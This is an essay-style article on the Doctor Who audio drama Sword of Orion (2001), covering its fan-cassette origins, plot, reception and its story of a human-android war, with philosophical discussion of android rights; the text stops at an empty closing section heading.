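# Doctor Who: Sword of Orion and its war over android rights

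## The play, its origins and its plot

*Sword of Orion* is an audio drama in the British science-fiction series *Doctor Who*. Nicholas Briggs wrote and directed it, and the production company Big Finish released it in February 2001. The story takes place during a war between humans and androids, manufactured intelligent beings indistinguishable from humans in looks and behaviour. The war grew out of the androids' demand for equal rights. The action stays light years from the fighting, on a scrap ship and a derelict where a secret agent has come looking for something that could break the stalemate.

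The Doctor, the hero of the series since 1963, is an alien who travels through time and space in the TARDIS, a ship that looks like a blue police box from the outside. When he dies he takes on a new face and manner, which lets another actor take over the part. Paul McGann, the eighth Doctor, had played the role on screen only once, in a 1996 television film, when Big Finish brought him back on audio. He travels with Charley Pollard (India Fisher), a young Englishwoman from 1930 whom he met aboard the airship R101 in the previous play, *Storm Warning*. She has never heard of a hyperdrive or an android, so the other characters have to explain such things to her aloud, which is useful in an audio play.

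The Cybermen are among the Doctor's oldest enemies and first appeared on television in 1966. They were once humanoids, but they replaced their bodies with machinery and removed their emotions. They add to their numbers by turning living people into Cybermen without their consent, a process called Cyber-conversion.

Big Finish, a British company founded in 1996, makes audio plays, many of them under licence from television series. *Sword of Orion* was the seventeenth release in its monthly *Doctor Who* range and the first to use the Cybermen.

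### From fan cassette to BBC 7

The story began before the company existed, as part of the Audio Visuals, an unlicensed series of *Doctor Who* plays that British fans made and passed around on cassette between 1984 and 1991. Briggs played the Doctor in all but the pilot and wrote many of the scripts under several pen names. Fanlore's *Audio Visuals*, a fan-written history of the series, lists *Sword of Orion* as number 17, a ninety-minute play by "Samuel Flint", a name Briggs had already used for a play called *The Mutant Phase*.

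Sources give different dates for the fan version. The critic Elizabeth Sandifer, in Eruditorum Press' *A Journey to the Edge of Space (The Sword of Orion)*, says it was written in 1988, while theLogBook.com's review, *Doctor Who: The Sword of Orion*, places it in the mid-1980s. Sandifer's date seems more likely, because the regular run of plays only began in 1985 and this was the seventeenth of twenty-seven numbered stories.

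It is harder to tell what Briggs changed for the remake. The blog review *Charley Pollard, Meet the Men From Mondas* (2006) reports that, in his foreword to the CD, he recalled typing the original on an old typewriter and leaving it alone for years before editing it. Some changes follow from the casting. The Doctor was no longer Briggs's own version, and the scenes with Charley and Ramsay must be new because both characters come from *Storm Warning*. Ramsay is the sick animal whose need for medicine sets the plot going. The androids of Orion seem to have been in the fan version already, since the blog review *Sword of Orion* (2022) counts them among the Audio Visuals ideas that were well suited to reuse. It also says the remake has better effects, direction and acting. Aggas (2016), in *Doctor Who Review*, did not know how closely the two scripts match line by line and asked his readers to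 tell him.

Several of the Audio Visuals people ended up at Big Finish. Gary Russell, who had produced the last season of the fan series, produced the 2001 play with Jason Haigh-Ellery. According to Sandifer, the group first won the rights to plays about Bernice Summerfield, a character from the *Doctor Who* novels, and did those well enough for the BBC to trust them with the Doctor. Three earlier Doctors signed up at the start. McGann's agent never told him about the offer, so he joined only after changing agents. When the company needed new plays, it remade a few of the best from its members' old tapes.

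The cast recorded *Sword of Orion* in Bristol on 16 and 17 May 2000, according to Tardis Wiki's *Sword of Orion (audio story)*. It was one of four McGann plays recorded in the same session. Fisher told Big Finish's magazine Vortex (2021) that they did all four in a week and got to know everyone, "like a little repertory company". Michelle Livingstone played Deeva Jansen, the captain of the scrap ship. Mark Gatiss had a short part as a scavenger called Thinnes, whom Briggs named after the American actor Roy Thinnes. Briggs also composed the music and shared the Cybermen's voices with Alistair Lock, the sound designer. From 2006, Briggs also voiced the Cybermen on television.

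The play came out on 26 February 2001, a month after *Storm Warning*. In 2005 the BBC's digital station BBC 7 broadcast it in a season of stories featuring McGann's Eighth Doctor, cutting some scenes to fit the slot. According to Tardis Wiki, the broadcasts led to a new series, *The Eighth Doctor Adventures*, which began on the same station in December 2006. The shortened *Sword of Orion* went on sale in a 2008 box set.

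### The plot

The Doctor and Charley land at the Garazone Bazaar, a market inside a city floating in space, to find medicine for Ramsay. Dockers load the TARDIS onto the Vanguard, a civilian scrap ship whose new captain, Deeva, is in a hurry to leave. The travellers stow away to get it back. The Vanguard then nearly hits a huge derelict, and Deeva's emergency manoeuvre throws the TARDIS, with them inside, onto the other ship.

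Something there batters a crewman to death. His shipmates find the Doctor and Charley with blood on their hands, and Grash, who runs a smuggling ring among the crew, wants to execute them on the spot, but Deeva refuses. Meanwhile, a Cybermat, a small worm-like machine that the Cybermen use for sabotage and signalling, has ridden back to the Vanguard on Grash's backpack. It wrecks the engines and signals to the derelict. Deeva and the Doctor return there, kill a malfunctioning Cyberman and find hundreds of corpses left half-converted when an ion storm interrupted the process. More Cybermen wake from cold storage. They put Grash and two others under Cyber-control, which controls the mind remotely without conversion, and the three let the Cybermen aboard the Vanguard.

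The Doctor breaks into the ship's secure computer and learns that the real Jansen is dead. The captain is an agent of the Earth authorities on Operation Sword of Orion, a secret mission to confirm the military value of the Cybermen. Deeva blasts a way out and leads the Doctor, Charley and the pilot, Ike, across open space to the derelict, where the Cybermen catch them. She offers the Cyberleader an alliance against the androids, but he dismisses it. The Doctor then offers to shield the ship from a second ion storm, and the Cyberleader has just agreed when Deeva opens fire. Ike falls, and a shot wounds Deeva as they run.

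The wound exposes artificial nerve tissue, revealing that Deeva is an android. She is also a double agent. She explains that the Earth authorities wanted the method of Cyber-conversion to use on their own troops, and never wanted an alliance. She means to take the method to Orion instead, perhaps for use on human prisoners. The Doctor will let her into the TARDIS only if she erases it. She says that she has, and he believes her. Then the Cyberleader seizes Charley and demands passage home. The storm tears the hull open, and Charley cannot breathe because a Cyberman has crushed her life-support pack. Deeva says "trust" and gives Charley her own pack. As the ship breaks up, the Doctor and Charley reach the TARDIS, but Deeva drifts away and the cold shuts her down. The Doctor thinks that someone may find her one day and switch her back on.

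The play gives no year for these events. Its only date is the string 300507, for the death of the real Jansen. Tardis Wiki begins its summary with the year 2503, which comes from a later play, *Neverland*.

### The dispute over originality

Much of the plot resembles *Alien*, Ridley Scott's 1979 film about the crew of a space freighter who board a wreck and bring back a killer. The DiscContinuity Guide's review of *Sword of Orion* lists the film first among the play's roots and identifies several borrowed elements: the derelict with its enormous pilot's chair, the shady android with a line to the master computer, and the plan to put the monsters to military use. In both stories the crew also grumble that exploring strange ships is not what they signed up for, and their superiors cite the small print of their contracts. One large difference is that the android in *Alien* carries out its employer's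 orders to the end, whereas Deeva deceives hers from the start.

The second influence listed in the Guide is *Blade Runner* (1982), in which manufactured people are banned from Earth and killers are sent after those who return. Briggs borrowed an idea from the film more than particular scenes. His androids, like the film's, pass for human and have no legal place in human society, but they have left for their own territory and can defend it.

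The play also draws on earlier *Doctor Who* stories. *The Tomb of the Cybermen* (1967) has a frozen army, humans who hope to ally with it, and Cybermen who tear their way out of plastic as they wake. The 2001 play recreates the sound of that tearing. In *The Wheel in Space* (1968), the Cybermen send Cybermats from a drifting rocket into a space station and take over the minds of some of the crew. The Guide points out that *Attack of the Cybermen* (1985) also has a Cyberman that wakes badly and runs wild. *Charley Pollard, Meet the Men From Mondas* compares the false murder charge to *The Robots of Death* (1977), where the crew of a mining vehicle blame the Doctor for killings that robots committed.

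The DiscContinuity Guide argues that television had used up nearly every option with the Cybermen, so Briggs put together a "greatest hits" that was more re-tread than reinvention and surrounded it with stock characters. It does praise the sound and music.

Sandifer says the play feels like a script from 1988 mainly because it is one, but adds that it did not stick out in 2001, when Big Finish was openly in the business of making "classic" *Doctor Who*. Aggas considers the play's age a real fault. He argues that an eighties story would have suited any of the other Doctors in the Big Finish range, but McGann was then the current Doctor and needed something more modern. *Storm Warning*, written for McGann, seemed fresher to Aggas despite its thirties setting. His complaint is fair as a criticism of the release schedule but weaker as a criticism of the script, and it has lost force since McGann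 stopped being the current Doctor in 2005.

The play's admirers mostly accept that it borrows from earlier stories. Cross (2023), in *Doctor Who Audio*, praises it as a new and improved version of *The Wheel in Space*. He admires how well Briggs handles the "base under siege", an old form in which monsters close in on a small, isolated crew. For its atmosphere and sense of threat, he ranks the play almost at the top of the Cybermen stories he had covered by then, with perhaps only *The Invasion* (1968) and *Earthshock* (1982) to match it. *Charley Pollard, Meet the Men From Mondas* gave it nine out of ten for execution and performances, while saying outright that it had all been done before. The 2022 blog review adds that the old material still works partly because Briggs keeps the Cybermen scarce for most of the running time, which makes them more frightening.

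The reviewers agree more than their verdicts suggest. Hardly any of them defend the Cybermen plot as new, but they disagree about the war behind it. Aggas had doubts about the rest of the play but loved the Orion background, which he thought gave the characters their depth and helped the story stand out. The reviewer at theLogBook.com goes further and treats the Cybermen as a red herring, an obstacle on the way to the real story. The DiscContinuity Guide's reviewer finds the Cybermen more interesting than the people around them.

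The order in which Briggs reveals information probably contributes to this. Androids get a passing mention in part two, when Grash suggests that the Doctor and Charley might be runaways from Orion. Nobody explains the war until part four, and Deeva's secret comes later still. For the first three of the four episodes, a listener hears a Cybermen story made of familiar elements, and may well have formed an opinion before the newer material arrives.

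Briggs agrees with theLogBook.com. He told Big Finish's magazine in 2021 that the play is "really about" the war between androids and humans, and that the Cybermen were only a potential army for whichever side was foolish enough to think it could control them. He was promoting a sequel about the war at the time, so he had a reason to emphasize it. But the fan cassette already had the same title, which refers to the war and doesn't mention the Cybermen.

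## What the androids demand and why Earth fights them

Nearly everything a listener learns about the causes of the war comes from one short conversation at the start of part four. Earlier scenes offer only hints, such as a radio bulletin in part one that casts doubt on reports of withdrawals in the Orion system, and a scavenger's hope of selling the derelict's weapons to the soldiers there. In part four, the Doctor and Charley are on the flight deck with Ike, the Vanguard's pilot, and have just found an Orion security code in the ship's files. Charley asks why there are no androids outside Orion, and Ike explains, though he thinks everyone already knows.

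### Ike's history of the war

The Doctor half remembers a law against androids and "genetic constructs". Ike replies that the androids outlawed themselves. He says they got "uppity" and began demanding rights, saying they were as good as real people. Then they formed their own tribunals and produced reports on the maltreatment of "non-human employees". The Earth authorities told them to stop or face the consequences. Demonstrations and riots followed, and because the military could not tell androids from people, Ike says, "all sorts got killed".

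The androids gave up on getting their rights and moved to Orion, where most of them had been built in factories. They told the humans already living there to accept androids as equals or leave. Most of the humans left. Ike says this was against the Galactic Charter and the war started over it about eight years ago. Neither side is winning.

Two fan reference works differ from Ike's account. In Tardis Wiki's *Orion War*, the humans could stay only if they accepted "android rule". This is a serious mistake, because the androids demanded equality, not obedience. The same article says the Earth authorities attacked in response, whereas Ike never says who fired first. The DiscContinuity Guide's entry on *Sword of Orion* gives the ultimatum correctly but puts the riots after it. In Ike's version, the riots happen before the androids leave and are probably part of the reason they go.

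Ike doesn't say who was rioting, what the tribunals found, or whether any human official looked into their reports. The word "employees" is the only clue to the androids' working lives, and it is an odd one because an employee can normally resign. If androids had contracts and wages, they already had part of the status of legal persons. If they had neither, "employees" was either a polite word for property or a status that the tribunals were trying to claim.

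He is also hostile to the androids, so he is easier to believe when he admits that the reports existed, that soldiers killed people indiscriminately and that humans could have stayed in Orion. But he can't speak for the androids, and the only one in the play is Deeva, a spy who spends most of it pretending to be human. The reviewer road-trip-girl, in *8th Doctor #2 (#17 Overall)*, thinks Deeva's plans for human captives are a questionable way to portray the side that just wants to be treated like people. The complaint is fair, because listeners have only Deeva to judge the androids by.

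### The case for each side

The best case for the androids is that they asked for little and tried other means first. They wanted to be treated as humans already were. They gathered and published evidence of abuse, and by Ike's own account they were threatened in response. After the killings they left, which should have satisfied anyone who didn't want to live beside them. They also had good reason to want their own territory, since their safety on human worlds depended on soldiers who couldn't tell them from humans and had fired anyway. Even in Orion, where they had the advantage, they didn't put themselves above the humans who remained. If all of this is right, the Earth authorities went to war with androids who had already left.

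Ike argues the other side badly, but it has considerable merit. Nothing in the play connects Orion's humans with the maltreatment or the riots, and most of them lost their homes. The androids arrived in large numbers and set terms on which the residents had no say. A government that lets one group drive its citizens out of a star system is not doing its job, however badly others had treated that group, and a charter is worth little if the first aggrieved party can ignore it. Most states would also worry about tribunals that answered to no government and judged employers.

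Ike calls the androids "fake". A forged banknote can pass every test a shopkeeper knows and still be worthless, because a note's value depends on where it came from. If androids are like that, their behaviour proves only that somebody copied humans well, and the people of Orion lost their homes to a convincing product. The fear of infiltration is also reasonable, because Deeva is secretly an android when she and Ike assure the travellers that there are none outside Orion.

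Ike also calls androids "uppity", which undermines this. The word is an insult for someone who has forgotten their place, so it only makes sense if Ike already thinks androids have opinions about themselves.

### The quarrel before the Cyberleader

The argument breaks out again in part four, when Deeva offers the Cyberleader repairs to his ship in return for an alliance. Ike has just lost three shipmates to the Cybermen, but he cheers up at the thought of what they would do to the androids. The Doctor calls the plan an easy solution to "a problem entirely of mankind's own making". Charley asks why people who created intelligent beings can't treat them with some respect. Ike tells her to go and live with her "fake mates in Orion", and she calls him a bigot, "no better than the slave traders".

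Charley's attitude has changed by this point. In the bazaar in part one, she complained that most of the creatures there weren't what she would call human, and when the Doctor teased her about interbreeding, she told him not to be disgusting. He had said he thought she would like a glimpse of the future of human society "in all its grim and grimy glory". She now repeats the phrase and says she sees what he meant.

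Her comparison is a natural one for an Englishwoman of 1930, to whom the slave trade was an acknowledged wrong of the previous century. It fits Ike's attitude, since slave traders also held that some people were inferior and fit for work, and treated any claim to the contrary as insolence. It fits his situation less well. Slave traders seized people who already had homes and families, while the androids were made in a factory, and there is no sign that Ike has ever owned or sold one. The comparison also assumes that androids are people, which is what made slave trading wrong and what Ike denies about androids.

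Deeva then asks, with apparent scorn, whether the travellers are "supporters of the android hordes", and says that they surprise her. This is how the human side talks, and the publisher's blurb for *Sword of Orion* also has the human race fighting "the android hordes". A first-time listener hears an officer's contempt, but to someone who knows that Deeva is an android, her surprise may seem real, since she has probably not met many humans who would speak up for her.

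Charley, who has just compared one side to slavers, answers that it isn't a question of taking sides. Her position is consistent. She and the Doctor are judging how humans treated the androids, and one can think that treatment wrong without wanting the androids to win by any means they like. When Deeva later suggests a use for human prisoners, Charley calls it inhuman, so she applies the same standard to both sides. Blaming the makers also has an advantage over backing either army, because a victory over the androids would leave the cause of the war in place. The humans who made one set of intelligent workers and refused them rights could do it again.

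Charley and the Doctor propose no solution. Neither suggests a truce or says what should happen to the humans who lost their homes. The Doctor only asks whether humanity shouldn't face the consequences of its "technological conceit" instead of reviving an old menace to do its dirty work. The Cyberleader ends the moral discussion by calling it irrelevant.

### Whether passing for human is enough

When Ike says the soldiers couldn't tell androids from people, Charley asks whether that wasn't the androids' point. Ike doesn't follow. Deeva makes the same point after her wound reveals that she is an android, asking what the difference is if she had them fooled.

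The case for android rights is partly practical, and that part is strong. Humans would be safer if androids had rights, whatever androids are, because unequal treatment requires a way to tell the two apart, and the Earth authorities don't seem to have one. The police in *Blade Runner* at least have a test. Here the soldiers kill "all sorts", and when Grash suggests that the Doctor and Charley are androids, they have no obvious way to prove him wrong.

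The moral argument is harder to complete. Androids differ from humans in ways nobody can see. Deeva has artificial nerves, and androids don't need to breathe. These differences matter here only if they affect moral standing, the condition of a being whose interests count for their own sake. Breathing seems irrelevant to that. Feeling would matter a great deal, but behaviour is only evidence of it. So the androids' likeness to humans doesn't prove their case, though it requires Ike to name a difference and explain why it counts, and he offers only their origin. Likeness is also a poor basis for rights, since an android with a metal face and the same mind would have just as good a claim and would get much less sympathy.

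### What makers owe

Charley and the Doctor both think the androids' origin also counts against the humans, but their arguments differ slightly. Charley thinks the makers owe the androids respect because they chose to make them intelligent. The Doctor says humanity should face the consequences, which he could equally say of a badly built reactor. During the quarrel he never mentions owing the androids anything, but his earlier sarcasm, when Ike complained that androids thought themselves as good as people, suggests he agrees with Charley.

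Both views are weakest on who "humanity" is. Some humans owned the factories or profited from the androids' work, but Ike flies a scrap ship, and many of the humans who left Orion may have had no part in it. The Earth authorities are easier to blame, since they could have acted on the reports but instead threatened the people who wrote them. Deeva also talks about the Orion factories as if they were still running, eight years after the androids took over there. If they are, androids now make other androids and owe them whatever makers owe, though nobody in the play mentions this.

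Philosophers have debated the same two questions about real machines. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that two beings can differ in moral standing only if there is a relevant psychological or social difference between them. They imagine artificial people living unnoticed among humans, and think it would be cruel to lower their status once they were discovered. This supports the androids' case only if they have humanlike feelings as well as humanlike behavior, because Schwitzgebel and Garza also warn that outward likeness can mislead. They think makers are somewhat like parents, who owe a child more than they owe a stranger.

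In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson also puts the burden on makers, but concludes that they must not build robots to which anyone would owe anything. By that rule, the Orion factories should never have opened. In *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she made an exception for a case close to the play's. She called the manufactured people of *Blade Runner* "modified clones" and said owning them would be wrong. Her *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026) is stricter and denies that any artefact can be a human's peer. Schwitzgebel's *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025) argues that artificial persons should be ready to rebel, even violently, against bad enough oppression. His book draft *Humanlike* (2026) repeats this, but also advises against making beings whose moral standing people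 can reasonably dispute, so he too might have opposed opening the factories.

### The ultimatum

Someone who accepts the androids' case so far can still object to the ultimatum, because exile is an unfairly heavy penalty for holding the wrong opinion. The demand itself was modest. On Ike's account, no human in Orion had to serve an android or give up anything except the privilege of treating androids as inferiors.

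Ike doesn't say what "accept" meant. If it meant obeying laws that gave androids equal rights, the androids were asking what most states ask of their residents, and someone who privately agreed with Ike could have kept quiet and stayed. If it meant professing a belief, the ultimatum was closer to a purge. Most of the humans left, which fits either reading, since they might have gone out of prejudice or fear, or because they expected a war.

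The claim to the territory is also unclear. Most of the androids came from Orion, and perhaps many of the humans did too. Coming from Orion is a good reason to want to return, but a weaker reason to decide who else may live there.

Ike says that "this" was against the Galactic Charter, but nobody quotes the Charter. He may mean the removal of the human residents, in which case the Earth authorities had a genuine grievance. He may also mean the equality of androids, since the Doctor remembers a law against them. Such a law couldn't show that the ultimatum was unjust, because the androids were disputing whether laws like it were just.

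On the first reading, the humans who left deserved their homes back, or at least compensation. Eight years of war is much harder to justify on those grounds, and nobody on the Vanguard mentions any attempt to negotiate. The humans who stayed in Orion would know best whether "equals" really meant equals, but none of them appears in the play.

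## Deeva and the Cybermen compared

Deeva is the only android listeners meet, and she spends most of the play with Cybermen. Their role is to kill people, as it usually is for monsters in *Doctor Who*, but they also have the method that both armies want. They are an awkward case for Ike, who thinks origin is what matters, because unlike Deeva, every Cyberman used to be a living humanoid.

Earl Green, the reviewer at theLogBook.com, calls the Cybermen "set dressing" and a distraction from the real story, but he admires Briggs for daring to use such popular villains that way. He is half right, since the attack on the Vanguard would work with almost any monster. One of the commentators in *Doctor Who villains echo concerns about technology* (2013) complained of a trend for using the Cybermen as a "generic enemy". But Deeva would have no reason to go to the derelict if the creatures there only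 killed people, because she has come for a way of turning people into soldiers. Cross takes the Cybermen more seriously than Green, and thinks the play makes it clear how horrible conversion is.

### Conversion and Cyber-control

In part three, Deeva and the Doctor are looking for the freezer where the Cybermen sleep, but they force their way into the conversion chamber instead, which they smell before they see. Hundreds of prisoners died there "in lingering agony" when the ion storm stopped the machinery. Their flesh has rotted, but the metal parts look new. The Doctor realises that the derelict is a factory ship, sent out to collect recruits. The androids were also made in factories, but they were built from artificial nerve tissue into beings who could demand rights, while the Cybermen's factory takes people who can already do so and turns them into soldiers who never will.

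In part four, the Cybermen put Grash, Chev and Vol through the process. They lock the three in pods and switch off Cyber-control, so the prisoners come to their senses with no idea what is happening. Grash asks to speak to the boss. Nobody explains what the primary phase does, but all three scream. The secondary phase is "neural integration", which presumably joins the brain to the machinery. As it begins, Chev says goodbye to Vol, and Grash demands to know what happened to Thinnes and Digly, the scavengers who died in the opening scene. He shouts that nobody kills his people and threatens to take out a contract on the Cybermen. One Cyberman observes that he is suffering "emotional trauma", another declares him unsuitable, and they kill him.

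The DiscContinuity Guide infers that conversion only works on a stable mind. That seems reasonable, though the limitation is odd for a process meant to remove emotion, and the Cybermen caused the trauma themselves. Grash is a bully who earlier wanted to use Charley as bait. His rage over his dead associates is about as close as he comes to decency, and it makes him useless to the Cybermen. The play leaves the fate of Chev and Vol open.

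It is harder to tell whether anything of the original person remains in the malfunctioning Cyberman in part two. It has battered a crewman to death, and the only word anyone has heard from it is "Destroy". When Deeva shoots it, it says "Help" and dies. The Doctor explains that a fault in the freezing process woke it only partly and left it without proper control of its movements. This explains its violence, but not why it said "Help". It may have been calling the other Cybermen or starting a longer sentence, or some of the original person may have woken up.

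*Spare Parts*, a later audio play about the Cybermen's origins, makes that last possibility easier to believe. According to The Escapist, the scientist in that play removes the converts' emotions to keep them from going mad, and doesn't think this makes them superior. If the same is true here, a Cyberman whose conditioning failed would be a prisoner discovering what had happened to their body. Neither Deeva nor the Doctor uses the word "prisoner", and the Doctor opens the corpse's faceplate and tampers with its nervous system until it moves.

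Cyber-control does less damage, since its victims recover their minds when it stops, but they can be very convincing while it lasts. Grash, whom Chev has just seen the Cybermen shoot, walks in and calmly says that he killed his attackers. He then tries to lead the others back to the airlock, where the Cybermen are waiting. Later, Chev persuades Vol to come and look at something she has found, which turns out to be the Cybermat. He goes because she sounds like herself. Deeva asks what the difference is between an android and a human if nobody can tell, and one possible answer is that it matters who is making the decisions. Deeva lies to everyone on the Vanguard, but as far as this play shows, she makes that decision herself.

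The Earth authorities want to convert soldiers to make them obedient. Deeva says the new troops would be emotionless and "totally obedient", which is what the androids stopped being when they demanded rights. After building workers who turned out to have minds of their own, the authorities now want to remove that independence from their soldiers. They do not trust the existing Cybermen, but apparently believe they could control Cybermen they made themselves. The Doctor warns Deeva that any Cybermen the androids created would destroy the androids as well as the humans. He knows the Cybermen better than anyone else aboard, but nobody in the play has tried creating new ones, and soldiers converted by a different army might conceivably stay loyal to it.

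### The case against emotion

Kit Pedler, who created the Cybermen with the story editor Gerry Davis, got the idea from a conversation with his wife, a doctor, in 1963. They wondered what would happen to a person with so many artificial parts that he could no longer tell whether he was a man or a machine. In *Sword of Orion*, the Doctor tells the crew that the Cybermen felt their emotions were holding them back. He adds that some people say the Cybermen removed their own souls.

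The Cyberleader is proud of the result. He says that Cybermen possess "the superior intellect", calls the Doctor "emotional, weak, inferior" and dismisses the quarrel about androids as irrelevant. He has some evidence on his side, since people with feelings are easier to blackmail and sometimes easier to fool. When he threatens to have Charley dismembered, the Doctor agrees to open the TARDIS, and the Cyberleader correctly attributes this to emotional weakness. Deeva similarly tells the Doctor that outrage blinded him to what she was really doing.

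But "inferior" is a value judgement, and the Cyberleader relies on it to decide whom he may cut up. He still has a morality, though a very crude one, in which superior minds may use the rest as material. Ike ranks people by origin and the Cyberleader ranks them by intellect, and each places himself near the top.

The Cyberleader is also less logical than he thinks. He insists that he will get home, though he has no engines. When the Doctor asks whether the ship can survive another storm, he admits that he doesn't know but has no other options, and the Doctor laughs at his "blind faith". *Doctor Who at 50* (2013) points out the paradox that these emotionless drones have the same desire to survive as the crew. Logic can't be their only motive, because logic alone doesn't establish that survival is worthwhile. But this doesn't prove that they have feelings, since an engineer could make a machine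 that protected itself without feeling anything.

### Deeva before the wound

Cross thinks Deeva is obviously up to something from the start, and he enjoys the way the play uncovers one secret beneath another. She has the supplies loaded without a check and drives the engines too hard. Chev notices that she never has a hair out of place, which is unusual on a scrap ship, and that her gun is very expensive. The gun also kills Cybermen when the crew's guns don't. She knows a lot about Cyber-conversion, which she attributes to a degree in galactic military history.

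All of this would suit a human spy, and when the secure computer identifies her as one, most listeners will probably think that explains her behaviour. A few clues only make sense later. She opens a locked door in part three, and the Doctor says she must be stronger than she looks. She is also curiously sure that he and Charley aren't androids. On the spacewalk, she worries aloud about "our air" running out, although she doesn't need any. Aggas, whose favourite character is Deeva, says you are never quite sure where her loyalties lie.

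The computer also gives her agent number, CGH 5/14, and the Doctor immediately teases her about it, asking whether her friends call her CGH or "just plain five stroke fourteen". After that he sometimes calls her CGH and sometimes Deeva. He thinks she is a human agent, but she was made in a factory, which makes the joke an unfortunate one. When he later offers to take her home, he calls her "Deeva, or whatever your real name is", and she doesn't tell him what it is.

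Her worst decision comes just before that. As part of his bargain with the Cyberleader, the Doctor has secured the release of Ike and the prisoners in the conversion chamber. Deeva opens fire as the Cyberleader orders his captives freed. She may have expected the Cyberleader to cheat, and his later behaviour suggests that he would have. But the shooting ends any chance of a release, and when the Doctor wants to go back for Ike, she says they can't save him. The Cybermen send Ike to the conversion chamber. The Doctor and Charley don't mention this when they discuss Deeva at the end.

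### Pain and prisoners

When the Doctor tries to examine Deeva's wound, she remarks that the blood almost looks real. She says the pain is "real enough" and that she believes it is a safety mechanism. The blood helps her pass for human, but the pain protects her by warning her of damage, as human pain does. Nobody thinks human pain is less painful because it has this function. If Deeva really feels pain, she has moral standing whatever her nerves are made of.

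Deeva's pain doesn't seem to be part of her disguise. Her groan makes the Doctor ask to see the wound, which she badly wants to hide, so if she could choose whether to seem hurt, she would have done better to keep quiet. She might still have sensors that only register damage. The DiscContinuity Guide mentions only "pain receptors", which would be compatible with either real pain or damage detection alone. The groan doesn't prove that she feels pain, but nobody has better proof that Ike does.

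A few lines later, she suggests that human prisoners of war could "be put to good use". When Charley protests that this is inhuman, Deeva answers, "We learn from our creators." That plausibly explains where she got the idea, since the Earth authorities are willing to convert whole regiments of their own troops, but it is a poor excuse. Children of cruel parents are still responsible for their own cruelty, and most of the prisoners probably had nothing to do with making androids. If androids are the equals of humans, they also deserve equal blame. The only thing in her favour is that she says "perhaps", so she may be speculating rather than describing a plan her side has approved.

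### The price of admission

The Doctor offers to take Deeva home if she erases the conversion method from her memory. Otherwise, he says, the Cybermen she creates will destroy "your people". She repeats "People?" as if she hadn't expected it. The Doctor calls androids people without question, whereas Ike was indignant that they thought themselves as good as people.

Deeva points out that she could force the Doctor to take her by threatening to kill him or Charley. He replies that he believes she can do "all the things human beings are capable of". This treats her as an equal, though it is hardly a compliment. She doesn't carry out the threat, but the Cyberleader arrives shortly afterwards and makes a very similar one.

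Deeva then asks how the Doctor can know that she won't lie about erasing the method, and he says that he trusts her. The bargain is strange because he asks her to delete a memory, which only a machine could do, and then takes her word for it, which would be pointless if she weren't a person. Neither he nor the listener can check whether she erased it.

The Doctor sets a condition for rescuing Deeva because she is carrying instructions for turning prisoners into Cybermen, and he would presumably have demanded the same of a human agent. He wanted to go back for Ike, who had earlier held Charley at gunpoint, and asked nothing in return. He also bargained for Grash, who had wanted to execute him, not knowing that Grash was dead. Neither man was carrying such instructions, so the condition is less unfair than it first looks. But Deeva is wounded, on a ship that is blowing up, and the Doctor can't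 claim that she agreed freely. She has every reason to say whatever will get her aboard, so his trust is either generous or reckless.

Her last word, "trust", seems to be a reply to him. An explosion covers the moment when she gives up her life-support pack, so the listener learns the word only from Charley afterwards. The Doctor says he thinks he understands but doesn't explain. Most likely she was telling him that she had kept her promise, though she may only have been trying to get Charley to take the pack. Giving up the pack is better evidence that she kept her promise, because an agent who still meant to deliver the method to Orion would have needed to reach the TARDIS. She risked less than a human would have, since she doesn't breathe and someone could reactivate her, but she had no reason to expect that anyone would.

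### The closing conversation

Back in the TARDIS, the Doctor calls it ironic that the Cybermen are arguably more human than Deeva. Charley asks whether he means because they were once human, and he seems to agree. Unconvinced, she says that the Cybermen tried to improve themselves and became monsters, whereas Deeva took what humans had given her and "improved upon it". The Doctor queries the words "we humans", and Charley teases him about being superior and mysterious.

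By "human", the Doctor means ancestry and Charley means character. Together, their remarks make a good argument against Ike. If human origins were enough to make someone a "real person", the Cybermen would have a better claim than Deeva, and hardly anyone who had met both would accept that. Ike could reply that human origins are necessary but not sufficient, so the Cybermen were once real people and gave that up, while androids never could be. Only Deeva herself counts against this version, so the case against it depends on how one reads her.

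Charley is also too hard on some of the Cybermen. The first ones may have chosen to change themselves, but the prisoners in the conversion chamber didn't. Any Cyberman on the ship could have started out as a prisoner like them, and perhaps the one that said "Help" did.

Charley's praise of Deeva has a more serious problem. If giving up the life-support pack is what proves Deeva's worth, an android has to be a heroine to earn what humans get automatically. Charley and the Doctor don't apply such a test to Grash or Ike, and it would be unfair to the androids in Orion who have never had the chance to rescue anyone. But Charley tells Ike that androids deserve respect before she knowingly meets one, and the Doctor calls them people while Deeva is still carrying the conversion method. The sacrifice therefore makes more sense as evidence that Deeva can care about someone else than as a condition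 for her rights. Even so, the play ends with Charley admiring her for it, and a listener could easily conclude that androids have to earn their rights.

The reviewer who objected to Deeva's plans for human captives also thinks the play bungles its android message, and calls the ending a "half-hearted about-face". The complaint about the ending is fair, because Deeva goes from proposing an atrocity to saving Charley within a few minutes. *Doctor Who at 50* makes a related criticism, that a central twist and its explanations all arrive in part four. But in objecting to her plans, the reviewer assumes that the androids' representative ought to be admirable. The case for equal rights doesn't depend on androids being nicer than humans, and a blameless Deeva would have suggested that it does.

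Ordinary listeners have disagreed just as sharply. On the website TARDIS Guide, kiraoho (*Review of Sword of Orion*, 2024) gave the play one out of five and reduced its message to "Racism bad". That fairly summarizes Charley's quarrel with Ike, but it leaves out the prisoners and the closing conversation. joeymapes21 (*Review of Sword of Orion*, 2025) was ready to dismiss the play until the last part gave him "a lot to think about".

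### The machines nobody defends

The play has other machines besides the androids, but nobody demands rights for them. The Vanguard's secure computer talks and recognises the Doctor's face. It screeches when he breaks into it, and he apologises. Charley jokes that it sounds as if he is murdering it, but neither of them wonders whether it minds.

The Cybermat gets slightly more sympathy. After shooting off the Cybermat's weapon, Vol asks whether it was alive, and Charley says she doesn't know. Vol decides it is harmless and "quite cute". The Cybermen then reprogram it to induce Cyber-control, and it takes over his mind.

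The androids obviously differ in having asked for rights, but asking can't be what matters. A programmer could make the computer recite their demands without giving it an interest in having them met. Ramsay can't ask for anything, yet the Doctor and Charley go to the bazaar because he is ill and they don't want him to suffer. Deeva is more like Ramsay than like the computer in this respect. She says that she feels pain, and she has aims of her own, which she changes when Charley is dying. The Cybermat does whatever the Cybermen last told it. The computer is harder to be sure about, because its screech is the only sign that it might feel anything, and nobody in the play looks into it.

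## The Orion War in later audio dramas

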